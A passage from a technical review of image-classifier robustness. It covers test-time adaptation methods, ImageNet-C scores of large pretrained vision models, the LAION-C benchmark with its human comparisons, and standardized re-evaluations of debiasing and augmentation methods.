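RDumb uses EATA's loss without the penalty and restores the original weights every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. Resetting loses little accuracy because the network adapts quickly. On the extra corruptions, its accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images and then fell more slowly than it had risen. Accuracy was 46.7% with resets every 1,000 steps, 42.1% with resets every 125 steps, and 46.4% with resets every 2,000 steps.

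RDumb had the best average in every column, but results vary with the backbone. With the transformer ViT-B/16 on CCC-Medium, the fixed network scored 42.0%, EATA 38.5% and RDumb 50.2%. EATA did worse than the fixed network even with its penalty, although it had done better on the 15 corruptions in sequence. Resetting doesn't always prevent collapse either. With a Swin transformer on CCC-Hard, RDumb scored 8.0% and the fixed network 9.3%, which is a collapse by Press and colleagues' own definition.

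### Recent results

Maharana and colleagues define continual adaptation as allowing no resets, which would exclude RDumb from the setting in which it beat the other methods. Someone running a camera has no reason to follow that rule, and later work has tried to improve the timing of the resets. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the model when the entropy or distribution of its predictions suggests that the images have changed, and reports gains of 2 to 3 points over RDumb on CCC-Medium. Those streams had one million images each instead of 7.5 million, so they are a weaker test of long-term stability.

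Scores can be much higher when the network is reset before each corruption. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) reports that a later version of EATA with a ViT-Base scored 65.9% at severity 5, with a calibration error of only 3.3%. This score is not comparable with the ResNet-50 results on changing streams because it benefits from both a better backbone and the resets.

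*Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (Zeng, Bao and colleagues, 2026) adapts CLIP, which is trained on captioned images and classifies a photograph by comparing it with descriptions of the classes. With a ViT-B/16 image encoder, CLIP's average accuracy on their ImageNet-C test was 24.5% without adaptation and 25.2% with Tent. However, Tent more than halved accuracy on Gaussian noise, from 11.1% to 5.2%.

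The paper's own method, SubTTA, aligns the main directions of the image features with those of the class descriptions, then discards whatever is outside the space the descriptions span. Its accuracy averaged 32.2% across the corruptions and was 21.2% on Gaussian noise. The strongest earlier method in the comparison, BATCLIP, averaged 30.1%. Nearly all the accuracies for single corruptions are multiples of 0.02 percentage points, which suggests that each corruption was tested on 5,000 images instead of the full 50,000.

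### Why adapted and fixed models need separate rankings

Unlike a fixed network, an adapted network has used unlabelled test images. The usual protocol also sorts these images by corruption and severity, so all the images in a batch have the same kind of damage. Almost all of the gain from re-estimation depends on this sorting, since shuffling the corruptions reduced the gain from 11.5 points to 0.2.

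A ranking that doesn't label which models were adapted would also mislead readers about training methods. A plain ResNet-50 adapted with RPL has an mCE of 50.5, so it would rank above an unadapted ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, which has an mCE of 53.6. But the second network reaches 41.7 when it is adapted to the same unlabelled images, so its training is clearly better. Schneider and colleagues proposed reporting separate scores for no adaptation, adaptation to eight images and adaptation to all 50,000.

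They also argue that scores without adaptation underestimate how well a network would do in many applications. A hospital scanner or a dusty camera damages every image in the same way, so the adapted score may be more realistic. A website that receives photographs from thousands of different phones is closer to the shuffled test, where re-estimation gained almost nothing.

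## Large pretrained models, and whether the corruptions are still new to them

The best published scores now come from networks much larger than ResNet-50, most of them trained on far more images than ImageNet contains. Even without adaptation, EfficientNet-L2 had an mCE of 28.3, far below the 53.6 of a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. But many of the images used to train these larger networks come from the web, where blur and heavy compression are common, so the ImageNet-C corruptions may no longer be new to them.

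### Scores from 2022 to 2025

The archived leaderboard *Domain Generalization on ImageNet-C* ranks the largest DINOv2 model first with an mCE of 28.2 (2023) and CAFormer-B36 second with 30.8 (2022). *DINOv2* (2023) reports the same figure for its model. The leaderboard omits EfficientNet-L2, whose mCE of 28.3 had been published by 2021 and nearly ties for first.

DINOv2 is a vision transformer that learns from images without labels or captions. It trains by producing matching outputs for different crops of the same image and by predicting the features of hidden patches. To turn it into an ImageNet classifier, researchers freeze the network and train a single linear layer, called a linear probe, on top of it with ImageNet's labelled photographs.

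*DINOv3* (August 2025) introduced a successor to DINOv2 with 6.7 billion parameters. Most of its training images come from a set of 1.7 billion, selected for variety from about 17 billion public Instagram images. Its mCE is 19.6 with a linear probe, though a newer model may have beaten this since.

Some of any mCE comes from mistakes the network would make on clean images too. If corruption never changed a network's accuracy, its error would be $E_{\text{clean}}$ on every corruption, and its mCE would be

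$$\text{mCE}_0 = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\frac{E_{\text{clean}}}{\bar E_c^{\text{AlexNet}}} \approx 1.29\,E_{\text{clean}},$$

where $\bar E_c^{\text{AlexNet}}$ is AlexNet's error on corruption $c$, averaged over the five severities. The difference between the actual mCE and this value is a rough measure of what the damage costs. The last two columns of the table are calculated this way.

| Network | Parameters | Pretraining data | Input (pixels) | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | mCE without damage | Difference |
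|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | none beyond ImageNet | 224 | 76.1 | 76.7 | 30.9 | 45.8 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S | 21 million | 142 million images | 224 | 81.1 | 54.4 | 24.4 | 30.0 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 86 million | 142 million images | 224 | 84.5 | 42.7 | 20.0 | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 300 million | 142 million images | 224 | 86.3 | 31.5 | 17.7 | 13.8 |
| DINOv2 ViT-g | 1.1 billion | 142 million images | 224 | 86.5 | 28.2 | 17.5 | 10.7 |
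| OpenCLIP ViT-G | 1.8 billion | 2 billion captioned images | 224 | 86.2 | 45.3 | 17.8 | 27.5 |
| DINOv2 ViT-g | 1.1 billion | 142 million images | 448 | 87.3 | 24.1 | 16.4 | 7.7 |
| Perception Encoder ViT-G | 1.9 billion | captioned images | 448 | 89.3 | 22.7 | 13.8 | 8.9 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-g | 1 billion | captioned images | 512 | 89.1 | 30.0 | 14.1 | 15.9 |
| EVA-CLIP | 18 billion | captioned images | 448 | 87.9 | 33.0 | 15.6 | 17.4 |
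| Web-DINO | 7 billion | uncurated web images | 448 | 85.9 | 31.2 | 18.2 | 13.0 |
| DINOv3 | 6.7 billion | 1.7 billion images | 512 | 88.4 | 19.6 | 15.0 | 4.6 |

DINOv3's mCE is only 4.6 higher than it would be if the corruptions had no effect. The corruptions lower its accuracy by roughly four percentage points, compared with 37 for ResNet-50. ImageNet-C therefore leaves little room to distinguish between networks that are better than DINOv3.

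### Robustness beyond clean accuracy

Comparing networks with nearly equal clean accuracy is a simpler check than computing effective robustness. With a linear probe at 224 pixels, OpenCLIP ViT-G and DINOv2 ViT-L have clean accuracies of 86.2% and 86.3%, but mCEs of 45.3 and 31.5. OpenCLIP is the larger network and had about 14 times as many training images, so neither network size nor the number of training images explains DINOv2's lower mCE.

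The training tasks might explain DINOv2's advantage over OpenCLIP. OpenCLIP learns to match images with captions, so it sees sharp and blurred versions of a photograph with the same caption only if somebody happens to post both. DINO-style training normally blurs the crops and changes their colours, and the network has to give matching outputs for the differently altered views. This resembles AugMix's consistency loss, and it also means DINOv2's advantage may partly come from augmentations that overlap with the test corruptions.

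DINOv2's advantage doesn't extend to every kind of unfamiliar image. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes, OpenCLIP ViT-G is 87.8% accurate, compared with 74.4% for DINOv2 ViT-L.

The newer networks in the table differ in the same way. Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 both learn from captioned images, and their accuracies on clean images are within 0.2 points, yet their mCEs differ by 7.3. DINOv3 has the lowest mCE, although it is less accurate than both on clean images.

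### The effects of data, architecture and size

*MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* (2022) best isolates the effect of training data. ConvFormer-B36 uses convolutions throughout, while CAFormer-B36 replaces them with attention in its later stages. Each has one version trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images and another trained first on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images in 21,841 classes. The mCEs are from the leaderboard and were all measured at 224 pixels.

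| Backbone | ImageNet only | ImageNet-21K first | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvFormer-B36 | 46.3 | 35.0 | 11.3 |
| CAFormer-B36 | 42.6 | 31.8 | 10.8 |
| Reduction from attention | 3.7 | 3.2 | |

The extra data lowered mCE about three times as much as the change of architecture. CrossNorm and SelfNorm together lowered ResNet-50's mCE by a similar amount, 10.9, without extra data. The pretrained networks also trained for 90 more epochs on a larger set of classes, so the gain doesn't come only from having more images. The leaderboard omits clean accuracy, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain goes beyond a general improvement in accuracy.

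The leaderboard lists three other models with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining, and the pretrained version always has the lower mCE, by 4.6 to 7.5 points. Resolution or other settings may also differ within these pairs.

DINOv2 gives the best comparison of model sizes. From ViT-S to ViT-g, mCE fell from 54.4 to 28.2 with the same image collection and resolution. Higher clean accuracy accounts for only about seven of those 26 points. The effect of size is clearer between ViT-L and ViT-g, where mCE fell by 3.3 while clean accuracy barely changed. The three smaller networks were distilled from the largest one, so the four are not independent training runs. The smallest DINOv2, despite its 142 million training images, has a slightly higher mCE than the ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix, which is about the same size and was trained only on ImageNet and distorted versions of it.

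A large model also needs suitable training data. Web-DINO is about as large as DINOv3 but was trained on uncurated images, and its mCE is 31.2, compared with 19.6 for DINOv3. It even does worse than the much smaller DINOv2 ViT-g. DINOv3 also drew 10% of its training batches from ImageNet, which could help on any test made from ImageNet photographs. DINOv3 differs from DINOv2 in size, data and training method, so it isn't possible to tell how much each contributed to the 4.5-point gain at high resolution.

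In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the image is changed, averaged over six kinds of change, including ImageNet-C. Ten times as much data was associated with a 3.2-point reduction in this share, and ten times as many parameters with a 13.4-point reduction. Larger models in this sample also tended to have more training data (the correlation was 0.59), so each figure includes some of the other effect. For CLIP models with the same architecture, more data almost always helped.

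*Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) shows that a new network can learn to imitate DINOv2's features without training on DINOv2's larger dataset. Its method, Proteus, uses only ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs.

| Size | DINOv2: clean accuracy (%) | Proteus: clean accuracy (%) | DINOv2: mCE | Proteus: mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 81.2 | 81.8 | 54.3 | 50.5 |
| ViT-B | 83.4 | 84.9 | 42.8 | 38.6 |
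| ViT-L | 86.3 | 86.2 | 31.4 | 29.9 |

The student networks have lower mCEs at every size, though they do about three points worse on ImageNet-A. This shows that one network can learn robustness from another using only ImageNet photographs, although the teacher still needed its 142 million images.

### Resolution and the linear probe

The test setup can affect scores as much as the choice of model. DINOv2 ViT-g has an mCE of 24.1 at 448 pixels and 28.2 at 224, although the two figures come from separately trained probes. CAFormer-B36 improved by only one point between 224 and 384 pixels. The published ImageNet-C images are 224 pixels wide, so a network with larger inputs normally receives enlarged copies. If researchers instead applied the corruptions to larger photographs, the same blur would cover a smaller part of the object and the test would be easier.

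Fine-tuning matters even more. MAE, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images, has an mCE of 61.4 with a linear probe on ViT-H, and 33.8 on the leaderboard, where the same backbone was fully fine-tuned. *DINOv2* notes that full fine-tuning is usual in the literature. A backbone with a poor probe result may therefore do very well after fine-tuning. The MAE ViT-H result also shows that a low mCE doesn't require web-scale data, because the model used only ImageNet images.

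The DINOv3 paper leaves ImageNet-C out of its comparison of the smaller models. *CanViT* (2026) points out that only the largest model came with an ImageNet classifier, so anyone testing the others has to train a probe first.

### The case for a new test

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C is no longer out of distribution for networks trained on web images. They searched LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, for the names of the corruptions and found noisy, blurred, foggy and pixelated images much like those in ImageNet-C. A network trained on LAION may therefore do well on ImageNet-C because it has seen similar corruptions in training rather than because it generalizes better.

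Finding examples doesn't establish how common they are, but even rare examples may be enough. In Mintun and colleagues' experiment, a small share of noisy training images was enough to keep error on noise low. ImageNet's photographs also came from the web and are stored as JPEGs, so even in the original test, some corruptions were probably not completely new to the models.

Li, Klein and colleagues designed six distortions that should be very rare online:

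- Mosaic replaces small tiles of the image with other photographs of similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the image sideways, offsets the colour channels and adds horizontal lines.
- Vertical Lines redraws the image as short, bent line segments.
- Geometric Shapes covers the image with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and similar figures.
- Stickers pastes 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs at random positions.
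- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14×14 grid.

Each distortion has five levels. The strongest was chosen so that either people or a ViT-B would do no better than guessing. At that level, shapes and stickers hide more than 90% of the object.

They applied these distortions to 273 ImageNet validation photographs from each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, producing 131,040 test images. Random guessing would be right 6% of the time.

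### Accuracy of models and people

Li, Klein and colleagues evaluated 58 models. They also tested 19 students, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click one of 16 icons. Each student classified 600 images, for 11,400 answers in total.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five levels. The CLIP models here had further training on ImageNet.

| Distortion | EVA-G | EVA02-L | CLIP ViT-L | CLIP ViT-H (LAION) | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ResNet-50, modern recipe | Best person | Average person |
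|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8 | 53.6 | 52.6 | 45.2 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 28.0 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Vertical Lines | 53.6 | 58.2 | 49.8 | 51.2 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 18.8 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitched | 70.8 | 78.2 | 68.2 | 69.8 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 20.8 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 97.2 | 93.6 | 98.6 | 88.2 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 23.4 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Geometric Shapes | 81.0 | 76.4 | 55.4 | 64.4 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 21.2 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
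| Stickers | 53.4 | 40.6 | 22.4 | 24.6 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 7.0 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| Average of all six | 67.5 | 66.8 | 57.8 | 57.3 | 54.1 | 50.2 | 19.9 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

On clean ImageNet, EVA02-L is 90.1% accurate, EVA-G 89.8%, the two CLIP models just over 88%, and this ResNet-50 81.2%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are general-purpose models from 2024 and were tested on a subset of 48,000 images. Their scores are weak evidence of how their current successors would perform.

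The best models beat the best people overall, but only because of the last three distortions. On the first three, EVA02-L averages 63.3% and the best people average 64.0%. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so the best person varies by distortion, and the human score for each distortion is the best of about six people.

Li, Klein and colleagues suggest that when stickers or shapes hide the object, the models use the background that is still visible. They also suggest that learning to reconstruct hidden patches, which was part of training for both EVA models, may help. If so, LAION-C has the same problem as ImageNet-C, because mostly covered objects aren't very new to a network trained to fill in missing patches. BEiT-v2, which was also trained on hidden patches, fits this only partly, since its large version scores 43.8% on Stickers but 11.8% on Geometric Shapes.

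People and models also make different mistakes. The measure for this is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. If two observers are each right half the time, they should agree on 50% of images by chance, and agreement on 70% gives a $\kappa$ of 0.4. Between models and people, $\kappa$ reached only about that level at best. Human accuracy is therefore a useful guide to how hard the images are, but a model that matches it isn't necessarily seeing them the way people do.

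### What a lower score says about exposure

Most of the models do much worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. This could be because their ImageNet-C scores depended on earlier exposure, or because LAION-C is harder. LAION-C is clearly hard, since the average person got fewer than half of the images right. Li, Klein and colleagues use the models' lower accuracy as one sign that LAION-C is less familiar, but accuracy alone can't separate the two explanations.

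Their other measurement compares image features from a CLIP network. The distance from LAION's images was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This supports the claim that LAION-C's images are less like typical web images, but very heavy damage to the images would also increase the distance.

Web-trained networks keep their lead on the new distortions. The CLIP ViT-H trained on LAION is 37 points more accurate than the ResNet-50, which trained only on ImageNet. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two tests (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.66, so about 83% of pairs of models come in the same order on both. Exposure to the corruptions during training therefore can't fully explain the progress on ImageNet-C. Li, Klein and colleagues likewise conclude that the best models have become better at handling unexpected images.

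Web-trained networks are also mostly larger, so their lead on LAION-C may come more from size than from data. A ViT-B trained on ImageNet-21K scores 47.1% on LAION-C, while a ViT-B trained on LAION scores 36.4%, though both have almost the same clean accuracy. The LAION-trained network uses larger image patches, which could account for some of the difference.

Exposure to distortions can greatly improve accuracy on them. Li, Klein and colleagues fine-tuned the CLIP ViT-H on 336,000 training photographs with the six distortions. Its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, and its accuracy on the strongest level of Vertical Lines rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. The gains on Geometric Shapes and Stickers are uncertain because the paper's two tables disagree about accuracy before fine-tuning. The distorted images still contained the information needed to classify them, but the network had lacked training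 on the distortions. This fine-tuning was intensive and used exactly the test distortions, so a few blurred photographs among two billion training images might help much less.

The OpenCLIP result suggests the same thing. OpenCLIP was trained on two billion LAION images, including blurred and compressed ones, and had an mCE of 45.3. iBOT, which was trained without captions on about 14 million images from ImageNet-21K, did slightly better at 43.9, even though its clean accuracy was four points lower. To measure the effect of exposure directly, researchers would have to train the same network twice on web images, once with the noisy, blurred and compressed ones removed, and compare the gains on ImageNet-C and LAION-C.

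### Exposure as a benefit

Exposure to corruptions during pretraining, like training on augmentations that resemble them, is an advantage when the same corruptions occur in use. Blur, noise and JPEG compression are common on the web because cameras and websites produce them, and many of the images a classifier receives in use will come from the same sources. A low mCE is then useful evidence whether it comes from exposure or a more general ability. Few classifiers will need to recognize objects covered by 600 geometric shapes, so ImageNet-C is the more relevant test for predicting performance in use.

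The benefit is limited to damage that resembles what was in the training data. A medical scanner or an unusual industrial sensor may produce artefacts that seldom appear online. For those artefacts, a low mCE from a web-trained network is weaker evidence of robustness than the same mCE from a network trained only on clean ImageNet photographs. LAION-C is a more relevant test for such devices, although its distortions are artificial and good results on mosaics don't guarantee good results on a faulty sensor.

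## Comparing methods under one protocol

Gains from different papers are hard to compare because the baselines differ. A plain ResNet-50 has an mCE of 75.0 in the paper on shape-texture debiasing, 76.7 in the original benchmark and 80.6 in the AugMix paper. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, removed one cause of this problem by testing 48 ResNet-50s with the same code on the same machine. None of the models was trained on an external photo dataset, so they differ only in how they were trained.

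### One test for 48 networks

The table shows top-1 accuracy in per cent for some of these networks. The ImageNet-C column gives the average accuracy over 19 corruptions, the 15 test corruptions plus the four extras. Contrastive methods learn without labels, usually by matching differently altered views of a photograph, and then train a classifier on top. PixMix mixes training photographs with synthetic patterns such as fractals.

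| Training | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2 | 41.1 | 39.7 | 63.1 | 36.2 |
| Stylised images only | 60.2 | 39.8 | 36.8 | 48.6 | 40.2 |
| Stylised and ordinary images | 74.6 | 46.9 | 43.3 | 62.4 | 41.6 |
| Shape-texture images, texture labels | 75.3 | 41.8 | 40.3 | 63.2 | 36.8 |
| Shape-texture images, shape labels | 76.2 | 47.6 | 44.5 | 64.2 | 40.6 |
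| Shape-texture images, mixed labels | 76.9 | 48.3 | 45.5 | 65.0 | 40.8 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 50.8 | 46.2 | 65.4 | 41.0 |
| PixMix, 180 epochs | 78.1 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 65.9 | 40.3 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 54.4 | 48.4 | 65.2 | 42.3 |
| PRIME | 76.9 | 55.3 | 49.0 | 64.3 | 42.2 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 59.5 | 51.3 | 63.7 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial, strongest | 54.5 | 28.8 | 31.9 | 41.9 | 34.8 |
| Contrastive (DINO) | 75.3 | 39.6 | 35.9 | 62.7 | 30.2 |
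| Contrastive (SimCLRv2) | 74.9 | 44.3 | 40.7 | 61.2 | 35.2 |
| Modern recipe (torchvision V2) | 80.3 | 50.0 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 41.6 |
| Modern recipe (timm A3) | 77.6 | 41.0 | 43.2 | 65.0 | 35.9 |
| Random convolution filters | 74.8 | 45.2 | 41.0 | 62.5 | 37.5 |

The network trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix has the highest ImageNet-C accuracy of all 48, 18.4 points above the standard network. AugMix alone gains 9.7 points, shape-texture debiasing with mixed labels 7.2, and joint training on stylised and ordinary images 5.8. Including the four extra corruptions raises the scores but hardly changes these gaps. On the 15 test corruptions, Schneider and colleagues' accuracies give gains of 18.9 points for DeepAugment with AugMix, 9.1 for AugMix alone and 6.0 for joint training.

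Nine of the ten modern training recipes score between 49% and 52% on ImageNet-C, more than shape-texture debiasing, although they are designed mainly for high clean accuracy. The tenth, timm A3, does no better than the standard network. Adversarial training gains at most one point, and its strongest version loses 12.

The results also settle a question that Li, Yu and colleagues left open about their shape-texture images, which combine one photograph's shape with another's texture. The network gains 6.5 points when trained with only the shape label, and mixing in the texture label adds just another 0.7. With only the texture label, the total gain is 0.7. Restyled images therefore help when they keep the label of the photograph that supplied the shape. That fits the idea that stylisation works as augmentation, which normally changes how an object looks but leaves it recognisable and keeps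 its label.

The network with random convolution filters gains 4.1 points, but gains of this size may not come from the method itself, because the network's training may have differed from the baseline's in other ways. Gavrikov and Keuper standardised the test but used networks that other researchers had already trained, with different optimisers and numbers of epochs. MoCo v3, a contrastive method, scores 37.8% after 100 epochs, 42.0% after 300 and 43.5% after 1,000, so training length alone changes its score by more than 4.1 points.

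The study also tests only one network for most methods, and it doesn't include ReBias, Learning from Failure, permuted AdaIN or CrossNorm. It provides a good ranking of the augmentation methods against stylised training, but doesn't show how most of the debiasing and domain-generalization methods compare.

### Do known biases predict robustness?

Gavrikov and Keuper wanted to know whether differences between how networks and people see can predict which networks generalise well. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which for $N$ networks without ties is

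$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between network $i$'s rank on the bias and its rank on the test. Their robustness score is the average accuracy on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar and ImageNet-A, so the correlations don't describe ImageNet-C alone.

Shape bias correlated strongly and negatively with accuracy on ordinary photographs. Among networks without adversarial training, it correlated significantly only with accuracy on sketches, renditions and stylised images, and that correlation was moderate. Among adversarially trained networks, robustness first rose with shape bias and then fell.

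Shape bias is a weak predictor of ImageNet-C accuracy, as individual networks show. DeepAugment with AugMix has a shape bias of 52% and an ImageNet-C accuracy of 59.5%. A network trained on noisy images has almost the same shape bias, 51%, but an accuracy of 44.4%. The torchvision recipe reaches 50.0% with a shape bias of only 17%. Still, across the 12 augmentation networks, shape bias and ImageNet-C accuracy have a rank correlation of about 0.6, calculated from the published tables, as Hermann and colleagues' results would suggest.

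The two frequency biases measure how much of its accuracy a network keeps when a filter removes part of the image. Low-frequency images keep only the broad outlines, and high-frequency images keep only fine detail. For each bias, Gavrikov and Keuper divided accuracy on the filtered images by clean accuracy and averaged the result over four filter strengths. Low-frequency bias had no meaningful correlation with robustness across all 48 networks, but it had a moderate positive correlation when they excluded the adversarially trained ones.

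High-frequency bias correlated positively with robustness, which is surprising because people can barely see anything in images that contain only high frequencies. But the benefit levelled off quickly, and even the best networks recognised only about a tenth of these images. Gavrikov and Keuper suspect that some networks have learned shortcuts in the fine detail, which would make high-frequency bias a poor thing to optimise for.

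The last bias is the critical band, the range of spatial frequencies in which added noise disrupts recognition. This band is about one octave wide in people and wider in networks. Networks with narrower bands tended to be more accurate on clean images and more robust, but the most accurate networks often didn't have the narrowest bands. The band's centre didn't correlate with any benchmark. The correlations across all networks disappeared when the band was measured with the original version of the test.

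None of the biases can therefore replace an actual measurement on corrupted images.

### Different pipelines for the same test images

Gavrikov and Keuper retested the methods because they found that some researchers had processed the test images inconsistently and others had copied the resulting scores. ImageNet photographs come in many sizes, so the usual procedure resizes the shorter side to 256 pixels and cuts out the central 224×224. The ImageNet-C images have already been resized and cropped this way, but some researchers repeat the procedure. Enlarging a 224-pixel image to 256 and cropping it back discards 23% of its area. The network then receives a different part of the scene, at a different scale, than in the clean test.

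Nobody seems to have established how much this changes published scores. It is one possible reason for the spread in the ResNet-50 baselines.

Taori and colleagues tested most corruptions twice, once on the saved ImageNet-C files and once on images corrupted in memory, because earlier work had found that the JPEG compression of the saved files could change accuracy significantly. The software that decodes a JPEG can also affect the result. The safest approach is to rerun the baseline with the same files and code as the new method.

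### Ten runs of each method

BiasBed, the testbed that Kalischek and colleagues built for methods against texture bias, standardises the training as well. They trained a ResNet-50 ten times with each method, normally for 100 epochs, and tested it after every epoch. They then compared three rules for choosing which epoch to report:

- the epoch with the highest accuracy on the test set itself,
- the average of the last 30 epochs,
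- the epoch with the highest accuracy on ordinary validation photographs.

The first rule chooses the epoch with the best test accuracy, which requires the test labels, and it is included only to show how misleading it is. On images reduced to edges, ordinary training scores 32.6% under this rule and 22.6% under the third rule, which chooses by validation accuracy. SagNet scores 32.7% and 25.3%. A paper that compared SagNet's best epoch with a baseline chosen by validation accuracy would report a gain of 10.1 points. Using the same rule for both gives a gain of 0.1 points under the first rule or 2.7 under the third.

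The next table shows accuracies under the third rule, with standard deviations over the runs. InfoDrop randomly switches off features during training, mostly those from repetitive parts of the image. The last two accuracy columns use ImageNet photographs distorted by DeepAugment's two networks. The average ranks, where 1 is best, are calculated from the published means on all ten test sets.

| Method | Clean | ImageNet-R | CAE distortions | EDSR distortions | Average rank |
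|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.8 ± 0.2 | 22.8 ± 0.4 | 44.4 ± 0.3 | 48.3 ± 0.5 | 5.45 |
| Permuted AdaIN | 73.2 ± 0.1 | 21.4 ± 0.3 | 42.8 ± 0.2 | 48.8 ± 0.3 | 6.50 |
| SagNet | 74.2 ± 0.5 | 21.8 ± 0.5 | 43.8 ± 0.4 | 47.7 ± 0.5 | 6.20 |
| InfoDrop | 73.3 ± 0.2 | 22.7 ± 0.3 | 44.4 ± 0.2 | 48.6 ± 0.5 | 5.30 |
| Stylised images only | 55.9 ± 0.5 | 25.0 ± 0.3 | 39.1 ± 0.5 | 40.4 ± 0.4 | 4.60 |
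| Shape-texture debiasing | 74.4 ± 0.1 | 27.4 ± 0.4 | 49.6 ± 0.2 | 51.3 ± 0.3 | 2.70 |
| DeepAugment (CAE) | 73.7 ± 0.2 | 27.8 ± 1.7 | 61.4 ± 5.8 | 55.8 ± 2.9 | 2.20 |
| DeepAugment (EDSR) | 72.8 ± 0.2 | 26.5 ± 0.5 | 52.3 ± 0.3 | 65.1 ± 0.2 | 3.05 |

BiasBed does not test on ImageNet-C. Its closest test sets are two sets of DeepAugment distortions, on which permuted AdaIN and SagNet show no consistent gain. This is further reason to doubt permuted AdaIN's improvement in mCE.

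To decide whether the methods really differ, Kalischek and colleagues used the Friedman test. It ranks the $n$ methods on each of $m$ test sets, averages each method's ranks to get $R_i$, and asks whether the averages are further apart than chance would explain:

$$\chi_F^2 = \frac{12m}{n(n+1)}\left[\sum_i R_i^2 - \frac{n(n+1)^2}{4}\right], \qquad F_F = \frac{(m-1)\chi_F^2}{m(n-1)-\chi_F^2}.$$

The result was $F_F = 7.46$ with $p = 0.000002$, so at least some of the methods differ. The Nemenyi test then compares them in pairs:

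$$z = \frac{|R_i - R_j|}{\sqrt{n(n+1)/(6m)}}.$$

With eight methods and ten test sets, two methods must be about 3.3 ranks apart to differ significantly at the 5% level. (The paper swaps $n$ and $m$ in its formula for this threshold.) No method was that far ahead of ordinary training. DeepAugment with CAE came closest, with $p = 0.053$, while shape-texture debiasing had $p = 0.21$. When Kalischek and colleagues left out the test sets that resembled some method's training images, these p-values rose to 0.24 and 0.51.

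BiasBed's non-significant result is weaker evidence against the methods than it sounds, because the Friedman test uses only one average per method and test set. With ten test sets, its power is limited however many runs there are. On ImageNet-R, shape-texture debiasing beats ordinary training by 4.6 points, and each has a standard deviation of 0.4, so the gain is very unlikely to be chance. But BiasBed does not establish that the method is better across test sets in general. Permuted AdaIN and SagNet both have a worse average rank than ordinary training, so the test's limited power probably doesn't explain why they show no significant improvement.

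One of the DeepAugment runs also looks wrong. In the last 30 epochs, nine of the ten CAE runs average between 62.2% and 62.7% on CAE distortions. The published average over all ten is 60.6%, so the remaining run must have scored about 43.5%, the same as ordinary training. Perhaps that run never received the augmented images. In the main comparison, this method would have been significantly better than ordinary training if it had ranked one place higher on a single test set, although two of those test sets use DeepAugment's own distortions.

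The baseline is also a weakness, because its clean accuracy of 73.8% is more than two points below the usual figure for ResNet-50. The shared training settings were therefore probably not the best. However, Taori and colleagues mention a similar result from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who found that ordinary training matched or outperformed the eight domain-generalization algorithms they tested.

### From simulated corruptions to natural photographs

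Debiasing is meant to help with changes in real photographs, such as an animal on an unusual background. Most of the methods Taori and colleagues tested did little to make classifiers more robust to natural changes, even when they improved results on artificial corruptions.

Effective robustness to corruptions correlated only weakly with effective robustness to natural changes on ImageNetV2, and not at all on ObjectNet (−0.01), which shows objects in a variety of scenes. The correlations were higher on two sets of video frames (0.61 and 0.52), possibly because video frames often have motion blur and compression artefacts. Taori and colleagues leave the cause open.

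More training data was the main exception, but it helped only some networks, and only slightly. EfficientNet-L2, trained on 300 million extra images, reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. A ResNet-101 trained on the same extra images had an effective robustness of −0.2 points, so it was no more robust than its clean accuracy would predict.

Results were more encouraging on ImageNet-R, where DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points, so an augmentation that works on corruptions can also help with paintings and cartoons. In the 48-network results, gains depend heavily on the test set. DeepAugment with AugMix gains 10.6 points on ImageNet-R but only 0.5 on ImageNetV2, while the torchvision recipe gains 5.5 on ImageNet-R and 6.4 on ImageNetV2.

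Gavrikov and Keuper found that accuracies on most of their benchmarks rise and fall together. This can be true without contradicting Taori and colleagues, because Gavrikov and Keuper compared raw accuracies, and a generally better network tends to score higher on every benchmark.

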